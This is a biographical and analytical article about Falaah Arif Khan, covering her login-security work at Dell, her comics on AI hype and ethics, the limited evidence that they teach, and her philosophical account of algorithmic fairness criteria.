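# Falaah Arif Khan, AI fairness researcher and comics artist

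## Who is Falaah Arif Khan, and how did she move from security engineering to AI ethics?

Falaah Arif Khan is an engineer from India who studies whether algorithmic decisions are fair and reliable, and draws comics that explain and criticise her field. She is a doctoral student at the Center for Data Science at New York University (NYU). Before that, she spent nearly two years in Bangalore at Dell EMC, Dell's data-storage arm, where she built software that distinguishes genuine users of a login page from attackers and bots.

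Khan now works on responsible AI and algorithmic fairness. Responsible AI is work on designing, testing and governing AI systems so that they do not harm or wrongly exclude people. It covers questions such as whether a blind applicant can use an online job form and who is responsible for a machine's wrong decision. Algorithmic fairness is the narrower study of whether automated decisions treat people and social groups justly, and how to measure that. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, one could ask whether the model approves men and women at the same rate, or whether it rejects creditworthy men and creditworthy women at the same rate. Each of these is a fairness criterion, a statistical condition for judging a model, and a model can meet one and fail the other. Choosing between them takes a moral argument as well as a calculation, and much of Khan's research is about that argument.

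The outline of Khan's career comes from her CV and the news items on her website, both of which end in the summer of 2023.

| Dates | Place | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | Shiv Nadar University, Greater Noida | Bachelor's degree in electronics and communication engineering, with a minor in mathematics |
| July 2018 – May 2020 | Dell EMC, Bangalore | Research software engineer |
| July 2020 – February 2021 | Montreal AI Ethics Institute (remote) | Artist in residence |
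| August – December 2020 | International Institute of Information Technology (IIIT), Hyderabad (remote) | Research fellow in machine translation |
| From October 2020 | Center for Responsible AI, NYU | Artist in residence |
| From September 2021 | Center for Data Science, NYU | Doctoral student |

Only five months separate her last month at Dell from her first at the Center for Responsible AI.

### Recognising a login by the way someone types

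Khan began working on security before she had a job, in her bachelor's thesis on protecting web logins with behavioural biometrics, which are measurements of how a person acts rather than of a face or fingerprint. One of her two supervisors, Sajin Kunhambu, worked at Dell. In 2018 she, Kunhambu and Kalyan Chakravarthy G. published a conference paper on the same idea, *Behavioral Biometrics and Machine Learning to Secure Website Logins*, and she built a working system at Dell.

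An ordinary login checks something the user knows, such as a password, or has, such as a registered phone, and a thief can steal either. Khan and her colleagues wanted to check how the user behaves while typing. They reasoned that someone with a stolen password would still type it differently from its owner.

In AIhub's *Interview with Falaah Arif Khan* (2020), Khan explained that a company has plenty of labelled examples of genuine users but very few of malicious ones, which she put at 0.1% or 0.01% of the total. A standard classifier learns by comparing examples of both kinds. Because malicious examples were so scarce, her team modelled only genuine users and measured how far each new login differed from that model.

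The tool for this was an auto-associative neural network, a network that learns to reproduce whatever goes into it. In outline, such a check works like this:

1. The login page records the user's keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements and turns them into a list of numbers, *x*. These might include how long the user holds each key down and the pause before the next one.
2. The network takes in *x* and tries to give the same numbers back. Its output is *x̂*. Plain copying would teach it nothing, so designers usually make the numbers pass through a narrow middle layer that has room only for regular patterns.
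3. Training uses normal logins, so the regular patterns that the network picks up are those of normal behaviour.
4. For each new login the system computes the error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between input and output. Familiar behaviour gives a small error. A script that fills in both boxes in the same instant gives a large one, and the system flags any login whose error passes a threshold.

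On her website, Khan describes an ambitious version of this system, in which a person's typing profile replaces their password. She told AIhub that the current work was on separating humans from bots, and that passwordless login was something one could imagine in the long run. According to her CV, the system running on Dell's login pages worldwide also separates humans from bots, which is easier than identifying individuals. Khan mentioned research which found that people fall into "typing types", much like blood types. If that is right, two people of the same type could be hard to tell apart, whereas a person and a crude script rarely would be.

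Because attacks are rare, even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones. If 100 of 100,000 logins are malicious, a check that catches every attack and wrongly flags just 1% of genuine logins will raise 999 false alarms, about ten for each real attack. If attacks are ten times rarer, the ratio is about a hundred to one. This is one reason to keep a person in the process. Khan said that in security, a flag from the model goes back to a human expert before anyone relies on it, and she thought many other fields should work the same way.

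### A CAPTCHA that redesigns itself

The second system dealt with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, with distorted letters to read or pictures to pick from. The name stands for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart". Khan objected to "completely automated" because, although computers ran the test, security experts had to keep designing new schemes as researchers published ways for software to break the old ones. She told AIhub that a scheme lasted a matter of months on average.

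Her framework, which she developed with Hari Surender Sharma, automates the redesign. It starts from a character CAPTCHA with as many adjustable settings as possible, including the character set, font and font size. Each setting has a weight in the program that generates the puzzles. The system tests the puzzles on people and on deep-learning models that the team built to break CAPTCHAs by reading the characters in the image. After each round, the generator shifts its weights towards settings that produce puzzles people can solve and the models can't, then makes the next batch. The designers therefore don't have to wait for an outsider to break the scheme before improving it.

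For the human side, Khan used Bayesian inference, which revises an estimate as evidence arrives. Suppose the system starts with no information about whether people can read a certain slanted font. If nine of the first ten people can read it, the estimate rises but remains uncertain because the sample is small. After 900 successes in 1,000, the estimate is about the same but much more certain. If bots read that font only one time in five, its weight should rise. If they read it as well as people do, its weight should fall, however comfortable people find it.

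Khan gave the framework three competing aims: resisting bots, sparing users effort, and limiting the resources it needs. She writes on her website that on character CAPTCHAs it moved steadily closer to these aims without manual redesign, and in her CV that Dell used it on login pages worldwide. She gives no figures for either claim, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. Shifting the weights can help only while people read some fonts better than bots do. After that, someone has to invent a new kind of puzzle.

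At Dell, Khan also wrote a filter, based on game theory, to catch bots that log in without a visible browser. Another of her programs, a forecaster, learned the normal pattern of traffic to a product and raised an alert when traffic departed from it. In August 2019 the office of Dell's chief information officer gave her its Game Changer Award for her work on login security.

She was also an inventor on three patent applications filed between January 2019 and March 2020, for the login check, the CAPTCHA framework and an event-based search engine. The US patent office granted all three in 2022, after she had left. Patent Leaderboard's *Falaah Arif Khan*, a listing of US patents by inventor, dates the grants to 14 June for the search engine, 12 July for the CAPTCHA framework and 20 September for the login check. AIhub's June 2020 profile called her the "youngest patent holder" at Dell, but all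 three were still applications then. A grant means that an examiner accepted the invention as new and not obvious, but it doesn't show how well the invention works.

### Why she changed field

Khan gave her reasons for the move in an AIhub interview in June 2020, while she was still making it, and in an account on her website from about 2023, when she was well into her doctorate. The later account is neater because she wrote it with hindsight.

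In the interview she described pitching a product to management and hearing the same answer to everything, "OK, use deep-learning". Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was behind most of the AI headlines of the time. She objected that the models do not work that way. For the login check, for example, somebody first has to notice that there are hardly any attacks to learn from, and then build the model around that fact. She did not much blame people who had bought into the hype, since they heard the loudest voices in the industry, and she said that she had bought into it too a year earlier. She gave this as a reason for drawing her first comic, not for changing career, but behind both was the complaint that people were trusting systems they did not understand.

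On her website, Khan emphasises her engineering work when explaining the move. She writes that working in industry showed her how hard it is to build models ready for real use, and how far the technology was from the sophistication the media described. By her account, nobody had yet worked out how to make models that stay reliable outside the laboratory. She says this led her to study robustness, generalisation (how well a model performs on cases unlike those it was trained on) and fairness.

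Her time at Dell supports this. A model on a login page changes how attackers behave, and their new behaviour changes the data that the next model will learn from. On AIhub, Khan concluded that you cannot build a model once and use it forever. The same feedback loop occurs in the decisions that fairness researchers study. If a bank uses a model to reject a group of applicants, it never finds out which of them would have repaid, so its next model learns from data that the first one shaped. Khan now describes her interest as the study of how AI affects its social setting and how that setting affects AI.

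Khan told AIhub that "we can't afford to think of social sciences and engineering as separate disciplines", and that whoever designs a system has to consider its social effects while designing it. Research on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning was young at the time, and she thought it was becoming a separate discipline. She feared that one group of researchers would work on fairness while everyone else carried on as before. She hoped to get involved early and help make fairness tests a normal part of building any algorithm.

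Her move from security to fairness was gradual, though. In the same interview she said she wanted to go deeper into reinforcement learning and online learning, in which a model keeps learning from feedback while in use, and she singled out security as the place to apply them. Her next research post, at IIIT Hyderabad, was not about fairness either. C. V. Jawahar and Vinay Namboodiri supervised her work there on machine translation of Indian languages. She studied whether translations stay good when the subject matter or the pair of languages changes, which applied the earlier question about reliability to a new setting. She seems to have settled on fairness over the following year. The 2018 login paper is the only security publication listed in *Falaah Arif Khan*, her record in the computer-science bibliography dblp.

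### New York University

AIhub announced in June 2020 that she would begin a master's degree in data science at NYU that autumn, but her CV lists no master's degree. It lists an artist's residency at the Center for Responsible AI from October 2020 and doctoral study from 2021. She doesn't explain the difference in her CV or on her website. AIhub also still introduced her as an engineer at Dell on 11 June, while her CV lists that job as ending in May.

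Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist and the founding director of the Center for Responsible AI, links Khan's residency to her doctorate. She became Khan's doctoral adviser and has co-authored most of her research papers and several of her comics. The center does research and also teaches people outside the university's computing departments. In the summer of 2022 it ran a six-week research programme with the Ukrainian Catholic University, and in the summer of 2023 Khan helped teach its free public course, We Are AI, to NYU librarians and other non-academic staff. The center suited Khan, who wanted engineers and everyone else to have the same conversation, and it was unusual in having a post for an artist.

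Khan describes her research with Stoyanovich as being about AI's effects on society and the moral and technical foundations of algorithmic fairness. Her security background shows in the work on foundations. She holds that asking whether a system's results are equally good for everyone makes sense only if the results are good in the first place. For example, a program that guesses at random treats all groups alike, but nobody should want it. So she also studies stability, meaning how little a model's output changes when something irrelevant changes, and validity, meaning whether a system measures what its makers claim.

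In 2024 Apple chose her as one of 21 recipients of its PhD fellowship in AI and machine learning. She and Lucas Monteiro Paes of Harvard were the two recipients in the category "AI for Ethics and Fairness". The fellowship provides doctoral funding, internship opportunities and a mentor among Apple's researchers. In 2025 she and researchers at Apple released two papers on bias in language models.

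She had apparently not finished her doctorate as of July 2026, when her profile, NYU Center for Data Science's *Falaah Arif*, still described her as a PhD student. The biography in it may be old, since it mentions nothing later than her first years at the university. There is also weak evidence from dblp, which had no dissertation under her name in September 2025, and from her CV, which gives 2021 to 2026 as the term of her NYU fellowship. The profile is inconsistent about who supervises her. Its biography says she works with Stoyanovich, but it lists Emily Black and Sunoo Park as her faculty advisers.

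## What do her comics say, and is there evidence that they teach?

Khan made her first comic while she was still working at Dell. She drew it by hand and scanned the pages, which carry the footer "Internal Use - Confidential", presumably added by office software. By August 2021 she had helped make nine more comics and a visual essay.

| Title | Date | Co-authors | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
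| *Meet AI* | April 2020 (second edition) | None | General public |
| *Mirror, Mirror* | 2020 | Julia Stoyanovich | Students, practitioners and others who know some data science |
| *Decoded Reality* (visual essay) | 2020 | Abhishek Gupta | People who design AI systems |
| *Superheroes of Deep Learning*, two volumes | October 2020 and August 2021 | Zachary Lipton | People who follow machine learning |
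| *Fairness and Friends* | February 2021 | Eleni Manis and Stoyanovich | As for *Mirror, Mirror* |
| *We are AI*, five volumes | May–June 2021 | Stoyanovich, as first author | General public |

### *Meet AI* and the trouble with hype

Khan's *Meet AI* (2020) starts from a news story. An auction house had sold *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, a picture produced by a deep-learning program, for $432,500, and commentators were telling artists to fear for their jobs. Khan responds by explaining the program, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which she draws as a two-headed demon. One head, the generator, makes pictures. The other, the discriminator, takes a mixture of these and real pictures and classifies each as real or fake. Training makes the discriminator better at telling them apart and the generator better at fooling it, and stops when the fakes look real. None of this requires understanding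 what a picture shows. Khan's example is a GAN trained on cat pictures from internet memes. It produced cats with captions in a made-up alphabet because so many of the training pictures had lettering.

In another panel, two doting parents stand for the media. Their baby, Lulu, has just said "relu", and they decide that she is a genius who will grow up to solve artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the full range of human abilities. ReLU is one of the simplest parts of a neural network, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Khan puts this beside the story of the chatbots that supposedly invented a secret language. She says the chatbots were learning from each other instead of from people, and had picked up each other's mistakes.

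Khan is just as critical of researchers. She compares their published work to Jenga, the game in which players pull blocks from a tower and stack them on top. In her analogy, researchers who overstate their results lay bad blocks, newcomers trust whatever is already in print and build on it, and the people who want to repair the tower are outnumbered. She also criticizes "math washing", the use of mathematics to make a product look neutral, citing Apple's statement that its fingerprint reader stores only a "mathematical representation" and no images. This example is weak because storing a template instead of an image is a real precaution against theft.

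Khan got the idea of a technical comic from Riccardo Manzotti, a philosopher in Milan who had worked in psychology and AI. She told Hayat, an online magazine, in March 2021 that she had been reading about theories of consciousness when she found one of his comics in an academic newsletter. She wrote to him, and he explained that he drew them for fun and to think clearly. Her satire draws more on Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Khan told AIhub that she had admired his blog post comparing deep learning with the Japanese series *Death Note*, and in January 2020 she published an essay on the same comparison. She also credited his paper on troubling trends in machine-learning scholarship, which criticizes speculation presented as explanation, needless mathematics, and language that makes simple programs sound human. All of these appear in *Meet AI*.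 She wanted to take the argument beyond universities, but a reader from outside would still struggle with "mode collapse", which the GAN page uses without explaining.

The comic presents warnings that AI threatens human existence as part of the hype. Khan points out that some of the people who issue them are also paying to put AI into our roads and homes. That is a reason to question their motives, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real, and the comic offers no other argument. It closes by advising readers to look at the method behind any startling headline, which it says will usually be a small improvement on something old. Checking the method is still good advice, but expecting only a small improvement, which was reasonable in 2020, would often be wrong by 2026.

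Khan also proposed ways to reduce hype. She told AIhub that laboratories should agree on a standard for press releases, where she thought science was turning into science fiction. She wanted well-known researchers to correct false claims as soon as they appear, because junior researchers cannot judge every field and tend to follow the loudest voices. She also wanted journalists to cite the part of a paper they are describing, since few lay readers will search the whole paper. This would take almost no effort and let readers check a story for themselves. But all of these measures are voluntary, and if *Meet AI* is right that exaggeration brings in attention and investment, the worst offenders have little reason to adopt them.

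### Power, and the Montreal residency

Khan spent her first residency at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that teaches the public about AI ethics. Her main work there was *Decoded Reality* (2020), a visual essay she created with Abhishek Gupta, who co-founded the institute. In its central image, a person sits writing code, and zeros and ones rise from the laptop into the air. The digits form chains around the wrists and ankles of one ghostly figure and wings on another figure, which is floating.

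*Decoded Reality* argues that ethical AI "is all about Power", because powerful people decide which work gets money, whom the models are for and which problems are worth solving, while vulnerable people bear most of the harm. Khan and Gupta call power a "confounding factor", a statistical term for a hidden cause that affects both of the things a researcher is comparing. Suppose pressure from regulators leads some companies to adopt a fairness test and also to treat customers better in other ways. A study of those companies might credit the test with improvements that the pressure caused.

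Khan and Gupta go further and conclude that power prevents purely technical and purely philosophical remedies from working. They would need cases in which a remedy failed for this reason, but the essay is meant to provoke and relies on images instead. Their conclusion also leaves room for remedies that combine approaches, as Khan's own research does with philosophy and statistics.

The essay was an exhibit at the Resistance AI workshop of NeurIPS 2020, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which also accepted *Mirror, Mirror*. In March 2021 Khan led a public discussion of it at MozFest, a festival about the internet. She also ran workshops for the institute on privacy and on the future of responsible AI in Africa. In September 2020 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published her plain-language summary of *Language (Technology) is Power*, a critical survey of research on bias in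 language software.

### Satire for insiders, and a primer for students

*Superheroes of Deep Learning*, which she made with Lipton, is her comic most clearly meant for insiders. Khan introduced it in September 2020 with a spoof news report, "Hope Returns to the Machine Learning Universe", in which superheroes have landed on Earth and nobody knows whether they will fight for good or evil. The premise is a joke about the field's habit of treating its famous researchers as heroes. The first volume, *Machine Learning Yearning*, takes its title from a handbook by Andrew Ng, one of the best-known teachers of the subject. The second is about machine learning in healthcare.

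*Mirror, Mirror* (2020), which Khan drew and co-wrote with Stoyanovich, is broader. Its three parts cover what work gets funded, whom models are for and what problems researchers are trying to solve. *Decoded Reality* raises the same questions about power.

The part on funding is about digital accessibility, which means making websites and software usable by disabled people. The comic uses the term "magpie mentality", after the bird's supposed love of shiny things, for the way money goes to other things instead. The drawings show accessibility people alongside a machine-learning department, and a cheer for accessibility alongside instructions for building artificial general intelligence. The Spanish edition, *Espejito, espejito*, reproduces these drawings with translated labels.

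The next part is about exclusion. One of its examples is Facebook's "real name" policy. Under this policy, the company locked out some people, including Native Americans, because their real names looked made up. This could happen without anyone intending it, if the people who wrote the rules assumed that everyone has a name like theirs.

The last part covers "AI snake oil" (products that cannot do what their sellers promise), the rewards that push researchers towards showy work, and who is to blame when a system fails. Its references include risk scores in American courts, a man whom police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match, and a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women.

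The title comes from a comparison between data and a mirror. If a company's records contain few women engineers, the mirror may be distorted because the records are poor, or it may accurately reflect a company that hires few women. Correcting the records fixes only the first problem. Khan and Stoyanovich have little patience with either the "tech-optimist" or the "techno-basher", and their story ends in "Optopia", somewhere between utopia and dystopia.

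Khan and Stoyanovich discussed how they work in a September 2020 Government Technology interview, *Comic Book Bridges Gap Around Education in AI, Ethics*. Khan said that they began by asking whom the comic was for. They repeatedly reworked some passages until a casual reader could follow them, and cut others that made sense only to one group. They wanted experts to find jokes that beginners could miss and still follow the comic. Stoyanovich said that AI and ethics are intimidating subjects, that people learn only what feels within reach, and that humour makes the subjects more approachable. She added that a comic lets them say things directly without giving offence.

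They also wanted blind readers to be able to use it, which was harder than they expected. They wrote a description of every image, but in the first version, screen readers, which read a page aloud, read the text in the wrong order. Chancey Fleet, an accessibility specialist, went through several rounds of corrections with them. They also chose a typeface designed for dyslexic readers and released a full transcript.

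### *We are AI*

In 2020, Stoyanovich said she was eager to start a series for the general public. She and Khan released it in spring 2021, with one volume for each session of a free course. NYU Tandon's *Innovative free course empowers citizens to advocate for ethical AI* (2021) announced the course, which the Center for Responsible AI developed with the Queens Public Library and P2PU, a non-profit that supports group learning. Every volume is available in English, Spanish and Ukrainian.

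The first volume, Stoyanovich and Khan's *What is AI?* (2021), drops the jargon of *Meet AI* and explains an algorithm through baking. *We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise that follows in the course. Participants write down a recipe for chicken noodle soup and then argue about whose is best. They find that the answer depends on who is asking, since a parent, a chef and a café owner want different soups, and that the same is true of an algorithm. Later sessions cover how machines learn from data, the ethics of self-driving cars, and bias in hiring. The last session is about a child-protection agency that uses software to estimate which children are in danger.

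One panel in the series is a "culpability line-up", drawn like a police identity parade. Stoyanovich and colleagues use it to illustrate their main message, that everyone shares responsibility for how AI is designed, used and overseen. This is reasonable as a call to take part but risky as an account of blame, because a company that has sold a faulty system would benefit from the idea that everyone is responsible. A library user can have a duty to speak up about such systems in future without sharing the blame for one that has already done harm.

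### The case for comics as scholarship

Khan sees comics as a way to publish research as well as advertise it. She told Government Technology that she would like a comic to be "just another deliverable at the end of a research cycle", with room for ideas that do not fit into a paper. She compared drawing one to the physicist Richard Feynman's test of understanding, which is to explain a thing to a child. If she cannot fit a topic into three or four panels, she has not yet understood it. In *Mirror, Mirror*, she and Stoyanovich argue that comics are especially good for literature reviews and for connecting fields such as law, philosophy and computer science, whose specialists do not read each other's papers.

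She made the case to researchers in a talk, "It's funny because it's true: confronting ML catechisms", at a workshop on rethinking the research paper at ICLR 2021, another large machine-learning conference. In 2022 she gave a version about "scientific catechisms" at DEBS, a computing conference. A catechism is a set of questions and answers that believers memorize, and a joke can make people notice that they are reciting one. She told Hayat that she hoped to see comics on university reading lists and researchers' publication records.

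Unlike a research paper, however, a joke doesn't have to give evidence that a reviewer can check. *Meet AI* asserts that for every conference that reviews its papers carefully, ten others exist to pad their members' publication lists. It cites nothing for the ratio, and most readers will take it as comic exaggeration, but a research paper could not have printed it. *Mirror, Mirror* does better, with a numbered list of twenty references. A comic seems to need at least that if other researchers are to rely on it.

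### Do readers learn from them?

The best evidence comes from the course. Stoyanovich and five co-authors, the last of them Khan, report on two rounds of it in 2023. The first was in person for 15 librarians and other staff at NYU in New York, and the second was online for 26 at NYU Abu Dhabi. Two librarians from the first group ran the second, as the organisers had hoped. Participants rated their own understanding out of ten before and after the course.

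| Round | Participants | Answered both surveys | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023, New York | 15 | 12 | 4.08 | 6.33 |
| Autumn 2023, Abu Dhabi | 26 | 18 | 4.19 | 5.89 |

Everyone who answered said the course had improved their understanding at least moderately, and two-thirds said it had done so substantially or very substantially. Yet most still called their understanding of algorithms fuzzy or moderate.

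These figures show that people felt they had learned something, but nobody tested them. People can overestimate how much they learned, or underestimate it if a good course shows them how much they had overlooked. All of them had volunteered, and 11 of the 41 did not complete both surveys. There was also no comparison group, so the course's effect can't be separated from what people were learning about AI that year because of ChatGPT.

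The evidence for the comics is even weaker. They were supplementary reading in a course that also had videos, discussions and case studies, so it is impossible to tell from the ratings how much the comics contributed. The only other evidence is comments. One participant liked the illustrations and said that they made AI "seem not so complicated", which fits Stoyanovich's view that intimidation is the first obstacle. Stoyanovich and colleagues say that teaching methods of this kind still need rigorous evaluation.

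A separate project examined whether disabled people could use the material. Stoyanovich reports in *All Aboard!* that three roundtables in spring 2022 brought together data scientists, social scientists, disability scholars and activists to review the videos and comics of *We are AI*. The 16 participants included Khan, Fleet and Amy Hurst, who directs NYU's Ability Project. Stoyanovich writes that the project improved the course and produced ten recommendations for other teachers, but she doesn't list the changes to the course. The NYU Center for Responsible AI's *All Aboard! Launch Event in Collaboration with New York Public Library* (2023) presented the resulting guide, which includes a case study on accessible comics. Khan writes on her website that the discussions shaped her later comics. A review like this can establish that a blind reader can get through a comic, but not that the reader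 then understands algorithms any better.

The closest thing to a comparison between the comics and ordinary prose is a class exercise. Students on a 2023 course at the City University of New York read *We are AI* alongside a ProPublica news investigation of court risk scores and an academic paper on accountability. They gave their impressions in nine posts on a course blog, including *Barriers of Entry*. They found the comics clear and inviting, and one student had already passed them on to colleagues. In eight of the posts, students also complained that the comics lacked depth or oversimplified. In two, they doubted that anyone would find the comics without already knowing the project's website, a serious problem for a series aimed at the general public. But these are opinions, and the three readings differed in subject as well as form.

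No published study appears to have compared Khan's comics with plain text covering the same material, though such a study would be cheap to run. Researchers could give half the readers a volume of *We are AI* and the other half its content as prose, then test both groups that day and again a month later. They would also need to let people stop whenever they liked and count how many finished, because Stoyanovich's main claim for comics is that they attract people who otherwise wouldn't read about AI.

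## What does she think makes an algorithm fair?

Khan doesn't think any one formula makes an algorithm fair. In work with Stoyanovich and the philosopher Eleni Manis, she argues that every fairness criterion rests on a judgement about what people deserve, and that designers should make this judgement openly before they choose a formula. She also argues that the usual formulas cover a single decision, and so leave out what happened to people before it and what will happen to them afterwards.

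Manis taught political philosophy at Franklin & Marshall College before she became research director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project in New York. The argument first appeared in a comic, *Fairness and Friends* (2021), which Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich intended as "the computer scientist's guide to political philosophy". In March 2021 they taught the material in *Translation Tutorial* at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness, and in June they released a paper, *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*. They revised several of their answers in a second paper, *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022).

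### Fair contests and fair life chances

The project draws on equality of opportunity, a family of doctrines in political philosophy about which factors should be allowed to affect access to desirable positions. Under all of them, race, gender and family background should not decide who gets a job, but they differ in how much of a person's history to consider. One principle, fair contests, requires that competitions be open to everyone and that the best-qualified person win. Another, fair life chances, requires that a person's lifetime prospects not depend on the circumstances of their birth.

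The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the difference with an imagined society where the contest is fair but life chances are not. The society chooses its warriors by open competition, but the children of warriors nearly always win because only they have had the training.

In the 2022 paper, Khan and colleagues distinguish four doctrines.

| Doctrine | What may affect the result | Opportunities it concerns | What the paper matches to it |
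|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Relevant qualifications, however people came by them | The decision itself | Blindness, calibration and predictive parity |
| Formal-plus | Relevant qualifications, corrected where the test misjudges a group | The decision itself | Equal error rates (equalized odds) |
| Luck-egalitarian | Choices and effort | The decision, earlier education and training, and lifetime prospects | Ranking people within their own group |
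| Rawlsian | Talent and willingness to use it | As for luck-egalitarian | Ranking within groups, plus support afterwards |

Blindness means removing attributes such as race from the data. It often fails because a decision-maker can guess the missing information. Khan and colleagues cite a field experiment on "Ban the Box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Employers without this information relied on assumptions about groups, which disadvantaged young black men with no record.

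The paper therefore turns to stronger criteria. Calibration requires that a score mean the same thing in every group. If 70% of the men who score 8 succeed, so should 70% of the women who score 8. Predictive parity requires only that the people selected, those above the cut-off, turn out to be qualified equally often in each group.

Formal-plus comes from Joseph Fishkin's book *Bottlenecks* and deals with skewed tests. Students who can pay for preparation get SAT scores that overstate how well they will do at college, while the scores of students who can't pay understate it. Equalized odds addresses this by requiring each group to have the same false-positive rate (the share of unqualified people the model accepts) and the same false-negative rate (the share of qualified people it rejects). A weaker version, confusingly named "equal opportunity", requires only the false-negative rates to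 match.

The other two doctrines are "substantive", meaning they concern life chances. Luck egalitarians hold that people should answer for their choices but not for their luck. Since nobody can separate the two exactly, the economist John Roemer proposed comparing each person only with others in the same circumstances. Someone at the 80th percentile of a poor group then counts as having made the same effort as someone at the 80th percentile of a rich one, even if their scores are far apart. The political philosopher John Rawls held that people who are equally talented and equally willing to use their talents should have equal prospects.

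The comic also includes libertarianism, with the slogan "You do you!". Libertarians accept any advantage that someone gained without cheating or force. The 2022 paper says this is not a form of equality of opportunity, because libertarians see no need to correct advantages of birth.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 are qualified in group A but 20 in group B. A perfect predictor accepts those 70 people. It makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it selects 50% of A and 20% of B, so it violates statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates. To select 35 from each group, the model would have to reject 15 qualified people from A and accept 15 unqualified people from B.

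An imperfect predictor could satisfy both criteria only by being useless. If *p* is the qualified share of a group, the selection rate is

(true-positive rate × *p*) + (false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

If the share of qualified people (*p*) differs between groups but the error rates do not, the selection rates can match only if the model accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

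Predictive parity causes a further conflict for real predictors because they make mistakes. Suppose the model accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of accepted people who are qualified | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

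The error rates are equal, but an accepted applicant from B is much less likely to be qualified than one from A. A stricter cut-off for B might accept 12 qualified people and 3 unqualified ones, so that 80% of those accepted are qualified. But the model would then reject 40% of B's qualified applicants and only 20% of A's. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when the groups' base rates (the values of *p*) differ, apart from special cases such as perfect prediction.

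Khan and colleagues read the theorem as a clash of values. They see predictive parity as rewarding the qualifications people already have, and equal error rates as reflecting a wish to estimate fairly how people will do in future. They argue that a contest cannot do both if the competitors have had unequal life chances. In the tutorial, they had earlier placed the conflict between formal and substantive equality of opportunity. The new version is better because the theorem is about two criteria for a single decision, and substantive doctrines cover much more than that.

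Khan and her colleagues apply this reading to COMPAS, the software behind the risk scores in American courts. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that among defendants labelled high-risk, about the same share of each race was rearrested. Khan and her colleagues interpret Northpointe's defence as formal and ProPublica's criticism as formal-plus. They find ProPublica's case more compelling because COMPAS is meant to predict the future.

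But Northpointe's figure is also about the future, since it counts later arrests. Both criteria compare the same prediction with the same outcome. One starts from the people the model labelled high-risk and the other from the people who were or were not rearrested, so Khan and colleagues are adding the contrast between past and future to the formulas. They also treat a difference in base rates as a sign of unequal life chances, which it often is, but the theorem holds whatever the cause. An insurer would face the same conflict with drivers aged 20 and 50, even though that age difference doesn't make their life chances unequal, since everyone who lives long enough will be both ages.

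*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) is harsher, arguing that the theorems mostly reveal conflicts between criteria that were poor guides to begin with. Khan and her colleagues would keep the criteria and ask what each is useful for.

### What a designer should do

They advise deciding what a position is for and then choosing the doctrine that fits. If the position rewards past performance, the designer should take the formal approach. If the aim is to find the people most likely to succeed, the designer should use formal-plus. A designer who wants to correct for past disadvantage should follow the luck egalitarians. Rawls's approach suits positions that will shape people's later chances, and it means accepting a less efficient choice now to increase equality later.

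The 2022 paper illustrates this with college admissions, and groups A and B can serve for the same exercise. Suppose that there are 70 places:

- **Formal:** the college applies one cut-off to everyone. With a perfect test it admits 50 people from A and 20 from B.
- **Formal-plus:** the college lowers the cut-off for a group whose ability the test underestimates. A perfect test needs no correction, so the result is the same.
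- **Luck-egalitarian:** the college takes the top 35% of each group, on the assumption that the gap between the groups comes from circumstances.
- **Rawlsian:** the college admits the same 35 from each group and gives those from B tutoring and scholarships, because they will otherwise have to work harder to do equally well.

Taking the same percentile from every group always produces equal selection rates, so the luck-egalitarian procedure leads to statistical parity, although the paper doesn't make this connection. The procedure also admits 15 people from B who are not yet qualified, and many of them might fail without the tutoring.

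Khan writes on her website that the kind of opportunity at stake can help a designer judge which criterion is appropriate. This is harder for some decisions, such as college admissions. A college place is a reward for school work, a judgment about future performance and a chance to develop, so all four doctrines could apply. An admissions office can use the framework to see what it is committing itself to, but it still has to decide which commitment is right, and people will still disagree about that.

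### Rawls in the comic and in the paper

The comic sums up Rawls in a slogan, "Equally talented babies must be given equal life prospects". The slogan leaves out his condition that people be equally willing to use their talents, but its mention of babies makes clear that equal prospects must begin early in life. In course slides that reuse the artwork, Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich depict his doctrine as a bouncy castle with trampolines that launch people towards the opportunities they seek. They conclude that equalized odds and statistical parity are "not truly Rawlsian", because when an algorithm is choosing among adults it is too late to give them the chance to build qualifications.

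The 2022 paper puts the doctrine back into Rawls's wider theory, which ranks equal basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second, and the difference principle last. The difference principle allows inequalities only if they most benefit the worst-off. The paper also offers a Rawlsian procedure for a single decision, which the slides suggested came too late. A college exists to develop people, so it can partly resolve this by offering tutoring, but it is harder to see what a bank should add to a loan.

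The tutorial gives the best example of why liberties come first, which the paper leaves out. It describes a hiring system that does not use disability directly but infers it from social media, such as the groups an applicant has joined. Such a system might satisfy a parity criterion and still lead disabled people to avoid joining those groups or talking about disability. Khan and colleagues call this fair but unjust.

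### An earlier map of the same ground

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues connected these doctrines to machine learning before Khan's team did. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018), they derived several criteria from equality of opportunity and interpreted the impossibility theorems as contradictions between moral assumptions.

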